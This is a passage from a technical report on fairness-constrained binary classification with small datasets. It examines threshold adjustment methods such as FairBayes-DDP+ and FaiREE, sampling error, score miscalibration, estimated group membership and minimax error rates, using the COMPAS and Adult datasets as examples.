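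Setting the thresholds on a held-out sample avoids the bias but increases the variance. If the analyst holds out 30% of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, the thresholds are based on 180 people in one group and 120 in the other. The standard error of the demographic parity gap then rises from 0.032 to 0.059, and that of the equal opportunity gap rises from 0.049 to 0.089. Fitting the model to only the remaining 70% of the data also increases the typical error of the scores by about 20%.

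Cross-fitting is a compromise in which the analyst divides the data into, say, ten parts and scores each part with a model fitted to the other nine. Everyone then has a score from a model that did not use their label, so the analyst can set the thresholds on the whole sample. The final model, fitted to everyone, will differ slightly from the ten that produced these scores, so the thresholds may not suit it perfectly. With a few hundred people in the smaller group, cross-fitting is usually a better use of the data than a single split.

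In *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification*, Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2019) used the same records to fit the scores and set the threshold for COMPAS and several other datasets. Their theory requires separate samples, but splitting such small datasets would have made the scores worse. They argue that fitting the scores estimates the relation between features and labels, while setting the threshold estimates the distribution of the features. This defence is reasonable when the model overfits only slightly, but not when its scores depend heavily on each person's own label.

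### Using people without labels

In the theory of Chzhen and colleagues, the separate sample does not need labels, which are often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain. A recidivism label takes two years to observe, while the features are available immediately. In the Broward County data, more than a third of the people assessed before trial are missing from the two-year file.

For demographic parity it is easy to see how the others could help, since the gap depends only on scores and groups. Equal opportunity seems to require labels, but Chzhen and colleagues estimate the true positive rate from the scores instead. They use the identity

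P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) = E[η_a(X)·Ŷ] / E[η_a(X)],

where both averages are over the members of group a. In other words, each person counts in proportion to their probability of having label 1. If three people have scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.45, the estimated true positive rate is (0.8 + 0.5)/(0.8 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 0.87. The method computes this rate for both groups and chooses the shift that brings the difference as close to zero as possible.

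Using predicted probabilities in place of labels can reduce sampling error even without extra people, because everyone contributes to the estimate and the randomness of individual labels drops out. If the scores are correct, the variance is multiplied by a weighted average of the probabilities. When the probabilities are typically around 0.5, this roughly halves the variance, and the standard error in the example falls from 0.049 to about 0.035. Adding another 1,000 unlabelled people in the same proportions would reduce it to about 0.024.

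The disadvantage is that the estimate now relies on the scores it is meant to check. If the smaller group's scores are wrong, the estimated true positive rate is wrong too, and more unlabelled data will not correct it. The unlabelled people must also come from the same population as the labelled people, which is doubtful if, for example, they have no labels because they spent the follow-up period in prison.

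Chzhen and colleagues fitted a random forest to a tenth of the records in COMPAS and Adult, then increased the unlabelled sample from nothing to eight tenths of the data. Over 30 repetitions, accuracy rose and the equal opportunity gap shrank as the unlabelled sample grew. With the largest unlabelled sample, the average gap was 0.05 on COMPAS and 0.04 on Adult. They proved that the gap tends to zero as the labelled and unlabelled samples grow, but gave no rate, because the rate depends on how quickly the scores improve.

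### FairBayes-DDP+ and tied scores

Bisection works well when the sample gap falls in small steps. It can fail when many people have the same score, as often happens with decision trees or with features such as age bands and charge types. If 40 of the 400 people in the smaller group share a score of 0.43, moving the cut-off just past 0.43 changes that group's positive rate by 10 percentage points. The gap might jump from 0.05 to −0.05, and no value of t would make it zero. Estimation error can also give people with the same true probability slightly different scores, and a cut-off between those scores would separate them arbitrarily.

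Zeng and colleagues address both problems with FairBayes-DDP+, the algorithm in their 2024 minimax paper. It first estimates the scores separately in each group. Their theory uses local polynomial regression, which fits a small polynomial around each point and gives nearby records more weight, but they note that other models can replace it in practice.

The algorithm then checks for a jump. It finds t_min, t_mid and t_max, the smallest values of t at which the sample gap is below δ + Δ, δ and δ − Δ respectively, where Δ is a small margin. At a large jump, the gap passes several of these levels at once, so the corresponding values of t nearly coincide. If t_mid is within a distance r of t_min, the algorithm uses t_min. Otherwise, if t_max is within r of t_mid, it uses t_max. If neither is close, there is no sign of a jump and the algorithm uses t_mid, much as FairBayes would.

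In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues set Δ to 0.1/log(log n) and r to 0.1/log n. With 1,000 people, Δ is about 0.052 and r is about 0.014. If the gap falls by 0.052 within 0.014 of t, that therefore counts as a jump, even if it comes from a dense but smooth cluster of scores. Both settings shrink very slowly as the sample grows, so an analyst with a small dataset should check whether the chosen t is sensitive to them.

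Finally, the algorithm adds an offset ℓ_a on each side of the cut-off. It predicts 1 for people who score more than ℓ_a above the cut-off and 0 for those who score more than ℓ_a below it. It treats everyone in the band between as tied and, in one group, predicts 1 for a randomly selected fraction of them, sized to bring the sample gap to its target. Suppose 43% of the larger group and 38% of the smaller group score above their bands, and another 10% of the smaller group scores inside its band. If the target gap is zero, the algorithm predicts 1 for half of the people in the smaller group's band and for nobody in the larger group's band, so both groups have a rate of 43%.

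The offsets shrink as the group grows. In the Adult experiment, they equal 0.1 divided by the cube root of the group's size, which would be 0.014 for a group of 400. Larger offsets make the gap less likely to exceed the tolerance, but they reduce accuracy because the algorithm randomises predictions for people whose scores are not actually tied. Two defendants with nearly identical records may then get different predictions at random, which a court might not accept.

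FairBayes-DDP+ still leaves ordinary sampling error. Zeng and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gap exceeds the tolerance by at most a term proportional to 1/√n, and that the algorithm's loss of accuracy shrinks at the best rate possible under their assumptions. In simulations with two equal groups and a tolerance of zero, the average absolute gap was 0.066 with 100 training records, 0.027 with 800 and 0.010 with 12,800. The optimal rule in that simulation predicts 1 for half of each group, so sampling error alone would produce average gaps of 0.08, 0.028 and 0.007. The simple formula therefore gives a good estimate of the remaining gap.

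On the Adult dataset, Zeng and colleagues used three features (age, years of education and weekly working hours), with sex as the protected attribute. Raising the tolerance from zero to 0.14 increased the gap from 0.008 to 0.135 and accuracy from 79.1% to 80.8%. At a tolerance of zero, two other methods that adjust predictions after training did about as well, with gaps of 0.008 and 0.007 and an accuracy of 79.0%. The experiment did not include FairBayes without offsets, so it does not show how much the offsets help. It also used more than 20,000 training records, far more than in datasets where sampling error is a serious problem.

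### FaiREE and a guaranteed tolerance

*FaiREE* (Li, Zou and Zhang, 2022) accepts only thresholds that keep the population gap within the tolerance with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The guarantee holds for any scores and any distribution of the features, provided that the sample and the new people come from the same population. This report keeps δ for the tolerance (α in the paper) and uses ε for the probability of failure (δ in the paper).

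For equal opportunity, the method uses an existing model to score a held-out sample. It sorts the scores of the label-1 people in each group and considers only these scores as possible cut-offs. If there are no ties, the share of the group's whole label-1 population at or below the k-th lowest of n scores follows a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution, whatever the distribution of the scores. With 160 label-1 people, for example, a cut-off at the 64th lowest score leaves about 40% of that population at or below it, with a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points.

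FaiREE can therefore compute, for any pair of cut-offs, the probability that the true positive rates differ by more than δ. It keeps the pairs for which this probability is at most ε, estimates their error rates from the held-out labels, and picks the pair with the lowest estimate. To save time, it can match each cut-off in one group only with the cut-off in the other that comes closest to the fair Bayes-optimal formula, which reduces the number of candidates from as many as n_0 × n_1 to at most n.

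The method loses accuracy because it has to reject some pairs of cut-offs. In the example with 270 and 160 label-1 people, cut-offs that give both groups a true positive rate of 0.6 have a standard error of about 0.049. With ε = 0.05, this pair just qualifies at a tolerance of 0.10 but not at 0.08. At 0.08, pairs that give both groups the same true positive rate qualify only if that rate is above about 0.78 or below about 0.22, because rates near 0 or 1 have smaller standard errors. To meet the guarantee with such a pair, the classifier must flag many more people or miss most reoffenders.

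Li and colleagues compared FaiREE with FairBayes on two artificial populations with 60 and 80 features, using samples of 1,000. Only one run in 20 had a gap larger than the value in the 95th percentile column.

| Population | Tolerance | FairBayes: 95th percentile gap | FairBayes: accuracy | FaiREE: 95th percentile gap | FaiREE: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 features | 0.08 | 0.265 | 66.3% | 0.073 | 62.1% |
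| 60 features | 0.12 | 0.297 | 65.6% | 0.115 | 65.7% |
| 60 features | 0.16 | 0.316 | 64.6% | 0.157 | 66.9% |
| 80 features | 0.08 | 0.676 | 60.6% | 0.075 | 59.5% |
| 80 features | 0.12 | 0.742 | 59.8% | 0.112 | 62.7% |
| 80 features | 0.16 | 0.765 | 58.9% | 0.153 | 63.9% |

FaiREE stayed within the tolerance in at least 95% of runs in all six cases. At the strictest tolerance, this lowered accuracy by 4.2 percentage points in one population and 1.1 in the other. At looser tolerances, it was at least as accurate as FairBayes. On the Adult dataset, which has far more records, the two methods had nearly the same accuracy.

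Sampling error in the thresholds is too small to explain the FairBayes gaps. In the population with 60 features, a sample of 1,000 contains about 490 label-1 people in one group and 120 in the other, which implies a standard error of roughly 0.05 for the gap. With a tolerance of 0.08, the 95th percentile should then be about 0.16, but it was 0.265. Overfitting is a likely reason, since the smaller group had only about 300 people and FairBayes normally sets its thresholds on the training data. Its accuracy also fell as the tolerance increased, which cannot happen when the probabilities are correct. The comparison probably shows the benefit of held-out data as well as that of FaiREE's rule for choosing thresholds.

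The method needs a minimum number of people before any pair of cut-offs can qualify. For equal opportunity, each group must have at least

log(ε/2) / log(1 − δ)

people with label 1, rounded up. For demographic parity the same number applies to everyone in the group. Equalised odds, which limits the gaps in both true and false positive rates, replaces ε/2 with ε/4 and applies the minimum to each combination of group and label. With ε = 0.05, the minimums are:

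| Measure | Who counts | δ = 0.02 | δ = 0.05 | δ = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone in each group | 183 | 72 | 36 |
| Equal opportunity | People with label 1 in each group | 183 | 72 | 36 |
| Equalised odds | Each combination of group and label | 217 | 86 | 42 |

These numbers are much smaller than an analyst needs for a useful classifier. They come from a rule that sets each group's cut-off at its highest sampled label-1 score, which predicts 1 for almost no one. Under that rule, the true positive rates can differ by more than δ only if more than a share δ of some group's label-1 population scores above its cut-off. The probability of this is (1 − δ)^n for a group with n label-1 people in the sample, and setting it equal to ε/2 gives the formula. For a rule with true positive rates near 0.6, each group needs about 185 label-1 people when δ is 0.10 and about 740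 when it is 0.05.

Choosing the best of many candidate pairs raises the minimum again. Each pair has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the tolerance, but the pair with the lowest estimated error may look good only by chance. To keep the final choice within the tolerance with at least 95% probability, Li and colleagues divide the allowed failure probability, ε, by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, ε becomes 0.0005, and the minimum for equal opportunity at a tolerance of 0.05 rises from 72 to 162. This correction is cautious because neighbouring cut-offs tend to exceed the tolerance together.

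A 30% held-out sample of the larger COMPAS file would contain about 290 white reoffenders, enough to meet most of these minimums. But at a true positive rate of 0.6, the estimate for the white group alone has a standard error of 0.029. Even if the analyst knew the other group's rate exactly and considered only one pair of cut-offs, 95% confidence would require a tolerance of at least 0.056.

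## How score errors become lost accuracy or remaining disparity

Even with perfect scores, some gap usually remains after threshold adjustment, because the analyst sets the cut-offs from a finite sample. Errors in the scores can also lower accuracy by putting the wrong people above the cut-off, or leave some disparity in place by distorting the estimate of the gap. Which effect occurs depends mainly on whether the analyst estimates the rates to be equalised by counting cases or by calculating them from the scores.

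### Demographic parity

In this example, a group has three equal-sized bands of people, whose true probabilities of having label 1 are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60. The analyst sets the cut-off so that the classifier predicts 1 for one third of the group, the same share as in the other group. With correct scores, this third is the 0.60 band. The predictions are right for 60% of the top band, 50% of the middle band and 70% of the lowest band, so accuracy in the group is 0.600.

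Now suppose the scores swap the top two bands. People with a true probability of 0.50 get a score of 0.60, and people with a true probability of 0.60 get a score of 0.50. The classifier still predicts 1 for one third of the group, but the people in that third now have a true probability of 0.50.

| Scores | Share predicted 1 | Accuracy | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
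| Correct | 0.333 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.250 |
| Top two bands swapped | 0.333 | 0.533 | 0.357 | 0.313 |
| Random | 0.333 | 0.511 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

The share predicted 1 is the same in every row because the analyst finds it by counting scores above the cut-off. That count is correct however inaccurate the scores are, so even random scores would satisfy demographic parity. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) gives a similar formal result for regression, where the predictions are numbers instead of labels. Its bound on the remaining violation depends on the size of the unlabelled sample used for the adjustment, not on the quality of the original model.

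This protection requires a fresh sample or scores that behave the same way on new people. It also applies only to the share of people predicted 1. If the other group's scores are correct and its bands are the same, the swap creates gaps between the groups of 0.071 in true positive rates and 0.063 in false positive rates, while the demographic parity gap stays at zero.

Score errors can reduce accuracy by only a limited amount. Swapping the predictions of two people lowers the expected number of correct predictions by twice the difference between their true probabilities, and the scores can put the two in the wrong order only if the sizes of their errors add up to at least that difference. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) proves a similar but general bound for LinearPost, a method for adjusting the predictions of an existing model.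 With two labels and known groups, the loss of accuracy under demographic parity is at most twice the average absolute error of the scores. In the example, the average error is 0.067, so the bound is 0.133, and the actual loss is half of that.

### Equal opportunity

True positive rates depend on labels, so the analyst estimates them either from the labels in a held-out sample or by weighting each person by their score, as Chzhen and colleagues do.

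The two methods give different results when the scores are wrong. After the swap, the people predicted 1 have a score of 0.60 but a true probability of 0.50. The calculation uses the score, so it gives a true positive rate of 0.60/(0.50 + 0.60 + 0.30), or 0.429, when the actual rate is 0.357. If the other group's true positive rate is 0.429, the calculation gives a gap of zero when the real gap is 0.071.

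An analyst who counted from labels would find the gap, apart from sampling error, and could close it by lowering the group's cut-off until the classifier also predicts 1 for one sixth of the next band. This raises the group's true positive rate to 0.429 and the share of the group predicted 1 to 0.389. Accuracy in the group becomes 0.544, still well below the 0.600 that correct scores would give.

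Xian and Zhao's analysis explains why demographic parity and equal opportunity behave differently. Their method uses one set of estimates for the labels and another for membership of the groups being compared. Errors in the label estimates only reduce accuracy, while errors in the membership estimates can also cause disparity. Under demographic parity, membership is known exactly if race or sex is recorded. Under equal opportunity, the groups being compared are "group 1 with label 1" and "group 0 with label 1", and a new person's label is unknown. The score therefore has to serve as the membership estimate too, so its errors can cause disparity.

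Xian and Zhao bound the extra gap by the average absolute difference between each person's score and true probability, after dividing each by its group average. For the swapped scores, this bound is 0.143 and the actual gap is 0.071. They also found that accuracy is more sensitive to score errors when the tolerance is small.

The calculation from scores is correct whenever the scores are calibrated within each group, even if they are not very informative. Xian and Zhao therefore recommend an additional calibration step, using more labelled data, when the user needs a small gap. With a few hundred people, this step also has estimation error.

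Which method is better for a small dataset depends on how much score errors bias the calculated gap. In the earlier example with 600 and 400 people, the equal opportunity gap had a standard error of 0.049 when counted from labels and about 0.035 when calculated from correct scores. The calculation therefore has a lower total squared error if score errors bias the gap by less than about 0.034. With ten times as many people, the bias would have to be below about 0.011. The analyst doesn't know the bias, but a calculated gap far from the counted one is a reason to distrust the scores.

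*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses the same calculation to estimate the best accuracy that any classifier could achieve at each level of disparity. The estimate requires only group membership and probabilities. The paper's guarantees assume that the probabilities are exact, and noisy probabilities are left to future work. However, one experiment did use scores from a logistic regression on the Adult data, and the estimated error at each level of disparity was lower than that of every competing method except one.

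Either a valid limit or overconfident scores would produce this pattern. If the three bands had scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.70, the accuracy calculated from them would be 0.667, even though no classifier that predicts 1 for one third of the group can exceed 0.600.

### Which errors new thresholds repair

The three-band group also shows how different types of error affect the results. In each row below, the classifier predicts 1 for the highest-scoring third of the group.

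| Error | Scores for the 0.30, 0.50 and 0.60 bands | Accuracy | True positive rate | Rate calculated from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| All scores a tenth too low | 0.27, 0.45, 0.54 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| All scores 0.05 too low | 0.25, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.440 |
| Overconfident scores | 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.600 | 0.429 | 0.500 |
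| Half of the top two bands exchange scores | 0.30, mixed, mixed | 0.567 | 0.393 | 0.429 |
| Top two bands swapped | 0.30, 0.60, 0.50 | 0.533 | 0.357 | 0.429 |

If the scores are too low, too high or too spread out but still rank people correctly, the right cut-off still selects the right people. Resetting the thresholds using rates counted from actual outcomes therefore repairs the gap between groups. Rates calculated from the scores themselves are less reliable. An error proportional to the score cancels out because it affects the numerator and denominator of the rate equally, but overconfident scores make the calculated true positive rate 0.071 too high, an error as large as the one from the swap. If both groups' scores are overconfident to a similar degree, much of this error cancels when the groups' rates are compared. But if each group has its own model, the smaller group's scores are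 likely to be more overconfident because its model overfits more.

Fixed cut-offs are vulnerable to bias in only one group's scores. Suppose that in the example with 600 and 400 people, all the smaller group's scores are 0.05 too low. If the analyst kept the cut-offs of 0.55 and 0.425, the classifier would predict 1 for 45% of the larger group but only about 40% of the smaller group. Running the FairBayes search on the biased scores gives a shift t of about 0.08 instead of 0.06, and the classifier then predicts 1 for about 43% of each group.

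The demographic parity gap is zero again, but the common selection rate is no longer the most accurate one, because the formula for the cut-offs assumes that both groups' scores are true probabilities. This adds less than one mistake per 1,000 people. The increase is small because, close to the best pair of cut-offs, the number of mistakes added in one group almost equals the number avoided in the other. Recalibrating the smaller group's scores would remove the remaining loss of accuracy.

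Bias in the labels is harder to detect. If police are more likely to arrest people in one group for the same conduct, the scores and the held-out labels will both reflect this. The true positive rates estimated from the scores and from the labels could then agree and both be wrong.

Random noise gives the same score to people with different probabilities. In the table, half of the people in each of the top two bands have the other band's score, so those scored 0.60 have an average probability of 0.55. Thresholds set from counted rates can still close the gap, and recalibration would correct the calculated true positive rate to 0.393. Neither can recover the lost accuracy, because the scores no longer distinguish the two bands.

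In a complete swap, by contrast, everyone with a given score still has the same true probability, so replacing each score with the observed rate at that score would put the bands back in order. Platt scaling normally would not, because it either preserves the whole ranking or reverses it.

An analyst who has lost accuracy to noise needs better scores. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) recommends starting with the best available model trained without a fairness constraint, then optimising the thresholds for each group. In its experiments, this was as accurate as any other method at the same disparity in error rates. This is some evidence that the usual errors in scores don't make threshold adjustment a poor choice, but it doesn't show how large those errors are in a small dataset.

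### Errors near the cut-off

An error in a score changes a prediction only if it moves the person across the cut-off. In the three-band group, the lowest band could have any score below 0.50 without changing who is predicted 1. A model's average error is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy lost, because its scores can be far off for people with very low or very high probabilities and still classify them correctly.

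When score errors change predictions, most of the people affected have true probabilities close to the cut-off, where each mistake reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose the errors are random with standard deviation s, and each 0.01-wide band of true probabilities around the cut-off contains f% of the group. A person at distance u from the cut-off ends up on the wrong side only if the error moves their score toward the cut-off by more than u, and this reduces expected accuracy by 2u. Adding up these losses over all distances gives an expected loss of about f·s² in the group's accuracy, with the share predicted 1 held constant.

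A six-parameter model fitted to 400 people typically has s = 0.06. With 1% of the group in each band, the loss is then 0.36 percentage points. Halving s reduces the loss to 0.09 points. Xian and Zhao's bound would allow a loss of 9.6 points at s = 0.06. The bound is far too pessimistic for ordinary noise because it covers cases where nearly everyone is close to the cut-off and the errors point the wrong way.

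The loss also depends on where the cut-off is. If moving it from 0.50 to 0.425 doubles the number of people nearby, the loss in the example rises from 0.36 to 0.72 percentage points, even if the scores are equally accurate. Such an increase is plausible for the group with the lower positive rate, because its scores are often concentrated around its overall rate and threshold adjustment lowers its cut-off towards that rate. In the larger COMPAS file, for example, 39% of white defendants reoffended. The other group's cut-off may move away from where its scores are most concentrated, in which case errors in its scores would reduce accuracy less.

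Errors in the thresholds also change more predictions where many people have probabilities near the cut-off, and both effects appear in the theory. The 2024 minimax paper by Zeng and colleagues assumes a margin condition, which limits how many people have probabilities close to the cut-off. The bounds in Sharma and colleagues grow with the highest density of probabilities in either group and with the size of the shift t. For equal opportunity, they also grow with roughly the square of the raised cut-off, so that part of the bound is about twice as large at a cut-off of 0.80 as at 0.56. These terms describe the error from estimating the thresholds, which remains even when the scores are exact.

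### Predictive parity

Predictive parity requires the positive predictive value, the share of people predicted 1 who have label 1, to be the same in each group. In recidivism prediction, this means that defendants flagged as likely to reoffend do so at the same rate in each group.

Small samples make it hard to estimate the share of people predicted 1 who have label 1, because the analyst can use only the people predicted 1. If the classifier predicts 1 for 40 people in the smaller group and 60% of them have label 1, the standard error is 0.077. Raising the cut-off leaves even fewer people to estimate the share from.

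Errors in the scores can also make parity at a given level impossible. With correct scores, the top band in the example has a positive predictive value of 0.60. After the swap, predicting 1 for the band with the highest scores gives 0.50, adding the next band gives 0.55, and adding everyone gives 0.47. If the other group's value is 0.60, no cut-off in this group can match it, so the analyst would have to lower the other group's value to reach parity.

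An analyst can calculate each group's positive predictive value from the scores by averaging the probabilities of the people predicted 1. If no score differs from the observed frequency at that score by more than ε, the maximum calibration error, this average is off by at most ε. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) proves that the gap in positive predictive value between groups is therefore at most 2ε for its method, and the gaps in its experiments were considerably smaller. However, the maximum calibration error can be large in a small group because it may come from a score that only a few people have.

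Group-specific thresholds are not always optimal for this measure. Zeng and colleagues proved that they are if every group's positive predictive value at the ordinary cut-off is at least as high as the highest overall rate of label 1 in any group. Their algorithm, FairBayes-DPP, checks this condition in the sample and recommends another fairness measure if it fails. The check is unreliable when few people are predicted 1. Suppose a group's true positive predictive value is 0.60 and the highest overall rate is 0.50. With 40 people predicted 1, the sample would wrongly fail the check about one time in ten.

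### When group membership is also estimated

So far, we have assumed that the analyst knows everyone's group. Some organisations do not record race or sex, or cannot use them when making a prediction, so the analyst must estimate group membership from other features. Demographic parity is then no longer protected from estimation error, because the analyst cannot count the share of people in each group who are predicted 1.

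In Xian and Zhao's framework, a person's cut-off is an average of the group cut-offs, weighted by the estimated probability that the person belongs to each group. If the group cut-offs are 0.55 and 0.425, someone with a 70% chance of belonging to the first group has a cut-off of 0.5125. Errors in these probabilities can widen the gap between groups by at most twice the average error divided by the group's share of the population. An average error of 0.02 therefore allows an extra gap of up to 0.08 for a group that makes up half the population and up to 0.40 for one that makes up a tenth.

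Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026) tested the two kinds of error separately in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*. Their method, FAUST, adjusts numerical predictions to meet demographic parity. They used three datasets: Adult (with age as the outcome and sex as the protected attribute), law school grades, and crime rates in US communities. On each, they required exact parity and added random noise to either the outcome predictions or the estimated membership probabilities.

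Noise in the outcome predictions increased the prediction error but left the gap near zero. Noise in the membership probabilities widened the gap towards its original size and barely changed the prediction error. This matches the separation in Xian and Zhao's theorem. But the noise was artificial and independent of people's features, whereas a model fitted to a small sample tends to make related errors for similar people.

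Analysts often use the membership estimates to assign each person to their most likely group and then apply that group's correction, but this can leave a disparity between the true groups. Generali Lince and colleagues give an example in which the corrected predictions have identical distributions in the two assigned groups, but 40% of one true group and 60% of the other fall in the lower half of the range. A cut-off in the middle would give a demographic parity gap of 0.20 between the true groups and zero between the assigned groups.

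FAUST instead weights each person using the membership probabilities, so people whose group is very uncertain have little influence on the correction. The next table shows the gap after each method as a fraction of the gap before correction. The gap is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one group's predictions would have to move to match the other group's distribution.

| Dataset | Group known | FAUST, group estimated | Most likely group | Average of the two corrections, weighted by probability |
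|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Law school | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

On the Adult dataset, assigning people to their most likely group removed only 15% of the gap, and averaging the two corrections slightly widened the gap. FAUST removed nearly as much of the gap as the method with known groups, but on the crime data it increased the mean squared error by 90%, compared with 64% when the group was known.

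The experiments also varied the amount of training data, starting at 100 records. On the crime data, which have 128 features, results were poor with 100 records, but with 500 they matched those from the full dataset. On the law school data, the strictest settings increased prediction error without reducing the gap further when there were few records, but this problem disappeared by 10,000 records. These results are for regression, and 500 records may not be enough for classification, where a small error near the cut-off can reverse a prediction.

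When group membership must be estimated, *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) provides bounds on the true violation of equalised odds and a correction that minimises the worst-case violation. The bounds require a fairly accurate group predictor. Suppose the predictor assigns 400 people to a group, 160 of whom have label 1, and the classifier makes 60 false positives and 50 false negatives among them. The conditions for the bounds hold if no more than 50 of the 400 actually belong to the other group. Checking this requires at least some people whose true group is known.

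## How much data is enough

The number of records an analyst needs depends on whether they care more about losing accuracy or about leaving a gap between groups. The most general theoretical result combines both in one measure and shows how quickly any method can improve as the sample grows. It does not give the number of records needed for a particular dataset, so an analyst also has to use standard errors, explicit bounds and simulations.

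### One measure for accuracy and disparity

Excess risk here means a classifier's error rate minus that of the best classifier that satisfies the fairness limit. It doesn't work as a measure in this setting because a classifier that violates the limit can have a lower error rate, which makes its excess risk negative.

In their 2024 minimax paper, Zeng and colleagues replaced it with fairness-aware excess risk. When the tolerance δ is small enough to move the cut-offs away from 1/2, this equals

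(error of the classifier − error of the fair Bayes-optimal classifier) + t × (DDP of the classifier − δ).

Here t is the amount by which the optimal cut-offs shift, and also the weight that converts the gap into units of accuracy. If the most accurate classifier already meets the tolerance, t is zero and the measure equals the ordinary excess risk.

In the earlier example with 600 and 400 people, the tolerance was zero and t was 0.06. A classifier that keeps both cut-offs at 1/2 has a gap of 0.13. If the people whose predictions change have evenly spread probabilities, this classifier makes about 3.9 fewer mistakes per 1,000 people than the fair rule. Its fairness-aware excess risk is −0.0039 + 0.06 × 0.13, or about 0.004.

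The measure is never negative, because each person whom the classifier and the optimal rule classify differently adds twice the distance between their probability and their group's cut-off.

However, the measure gives the gap little weight when t is small. With t = 0.06, an excess gap of 5 percentage points counts as much as 0.3 points of accuracy. Sampling error in the thresholds affects the measure even less. In the example, a sampling error of one standard error leaves a population gap of 0.032 but adds only about 0.0002 to the fairness-aware excess risk, because higher accuracy offsets nearly all of the penalty. A classifier can therefore do well on this measure even when its gap exceeds the tolerance by several percentage points.

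### Smoothness, dimension and margin

How quickly the risk can fall depends on three properties of the population.

The smoothness β describes how gradually the true probability η_a changes between people with similar features. With β = 1, the difference between two people's probabilities is at most a constant times the distance between their features. With β = 2, the slope of the probability also changes gradually, so more distant records are more informative. In general, a polynomial of degree below β approximates η_a near any point, with an error of at most a constant times the distance from that point raised to the power β.

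The dimension d is the number of features. Adding features moves records farther apart, so fewer people are similar to any given person.

The margin γ describes how many people have probabilities close to their group's cut-off. The share of people within a small distance u of the cut-off is at most a constant times u^γ. With γ = 1, halving the distance halves this limit, as happens when probabilities are spread in an ordinary, continuous way around the cut-off. With γ = 4, halving the distance divides the limit by 16, so the cut-off lies in a nearly empty region between people with lower and higher probabilities.

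### The minimax lower bound

Zeng and colleagues proved that, for any method of building a classifier from n records, some population with the given β, d and γ produces an expected fairness-aware excess risk of at least

C × [n^(−(γ+1)β/(2β+d)) + n^(−(γ+1)/(2γ))],

where C is a positive constant that does not depend on n. This is a minimax lower bound, meaning that it limits how well even the best method can do on the population that is hardest for it. FairBayes-DDP+ achieves the same rate, so no one can prove a faster one under these assumptions.

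The first term comes from errors in the probabilities. Suppose the analyst estimates a person's probability from the labels of everyone within a distance h. The bias is about h^β. The number of people within that distance is proportional to n·h^d, so the standard error is proportional to 1/√(n·h^d). The two errors are equal when h is about n^(−1/(2β+d)), which gives a typical score error s of about n^(−β/(2β+d)). The classifier's wrong predictions are mainly for people within s of the cut-off. These people make up a share s^γ of the population and each adds about s to the risk, so the total is s^(γ+1). With γ = 1, this is the s² in the earlier formula for lost accuracy.

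The second term comes from errors in the thresholds. The sample gap has a standard error proportional to 1/√n. Moving the thresholds by u changes the gap by about u^γ, so a shift is too small to detect when u^γ is below about 1/√n. This leaves an error of about n^(−1/(2γ)) in the thresholds, and raising that error to the power γ + 1 gives the second term.

This argument also requires a minimum number of people near the cut-off, because otherwise the gap would barely change with t. The paper gives the exponent in that condition as 1/γ, which contradicts the upper limit of u^γ whenever γ is above 1. This is probably a misprint for γ, which fits the stated rate.

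Zeng and colleagues proved that no method can avoid the second term by constructing two populations that have different optimal thresholds but are too similar to tell apart reliably from n records, so any method must do badly on at least one of them. The second term disappears if the most accurate classifier already meets the tolerance, since both cut-offs are then 1/2. It also disappears if the gap jumps past δ at a single value of t, because the analyst can locate a jump more precisely than a gradual change.

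### When the thresholds are the bottleneck

The term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly, so it eventually dominates. This term is the error in the probabilities in the first case below and the error in the thresholds in the second.

| β, d, γ | Exponent for probabilities | Exponent for thresholds | Increase in n that halves the probability term | Increase in n that halves the threshold term |
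|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 times | 2 times |
| 1, 4, 4 | 5/6 | 5/8 | 2.3 times | 3 times |

Comparing the two exponents shows that the thresholds are the bottleneck when

γ > 1 + d/(2β).

In the second case, the right-hand side is 3 and γ is 4. If γ is 1, the condition fails for all β and d. The theorem also assumes that γβ is at most d, the number of features, so both conditions can hold only if d is more than twice β.

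The paper's finding that fairness adds error in finite samples has limited practical importance. Estimating the thresholds always adds some error, but it slows the rate at which error falls with sample size only if unusually few people have probabilities near the cut-offs. Mistakes are also rare in such populations. Even with this slowdown, error falls faster in the second case (exponent 5/8) than in the first (1/2).

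### Rates and a dataset of a few thousand

An analyst with 3,000 records cannot use this bound to tell whether that is enough, because the theorem proves only that C is positive. With an exponent of 1/2, the bound at n = 3,000 is 0.018 if C is 1 and 0.0018 if C is 0.1, and the second would hardly matter.

The exponents do not determine which error is larger at a given sample size either. In the second case, suppose the error from the probabilities is 10·n^(−5/6) and the error from the thresholds is n^(−5/8). The error from the probabilities is larger until n reaches about 63,000, after which the error from the thresholds is larger.

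The analyst would also have to know β and γ. People at the margin are those very close to the cut-off, and a group of 400 may have only four people in each 0.01-wide band of probabilities. If the scores are typically off by 0.06, the analyst cannot tell which four belong in the band at the cut-off.

The theorem assumes that the features are continuous and that their density is neither too high nor too low at any values that occur in the population. The usual COMPAS features include age in whole years, the number of prior offences and the type of charge, so they do not satisfy this assumption exactly.

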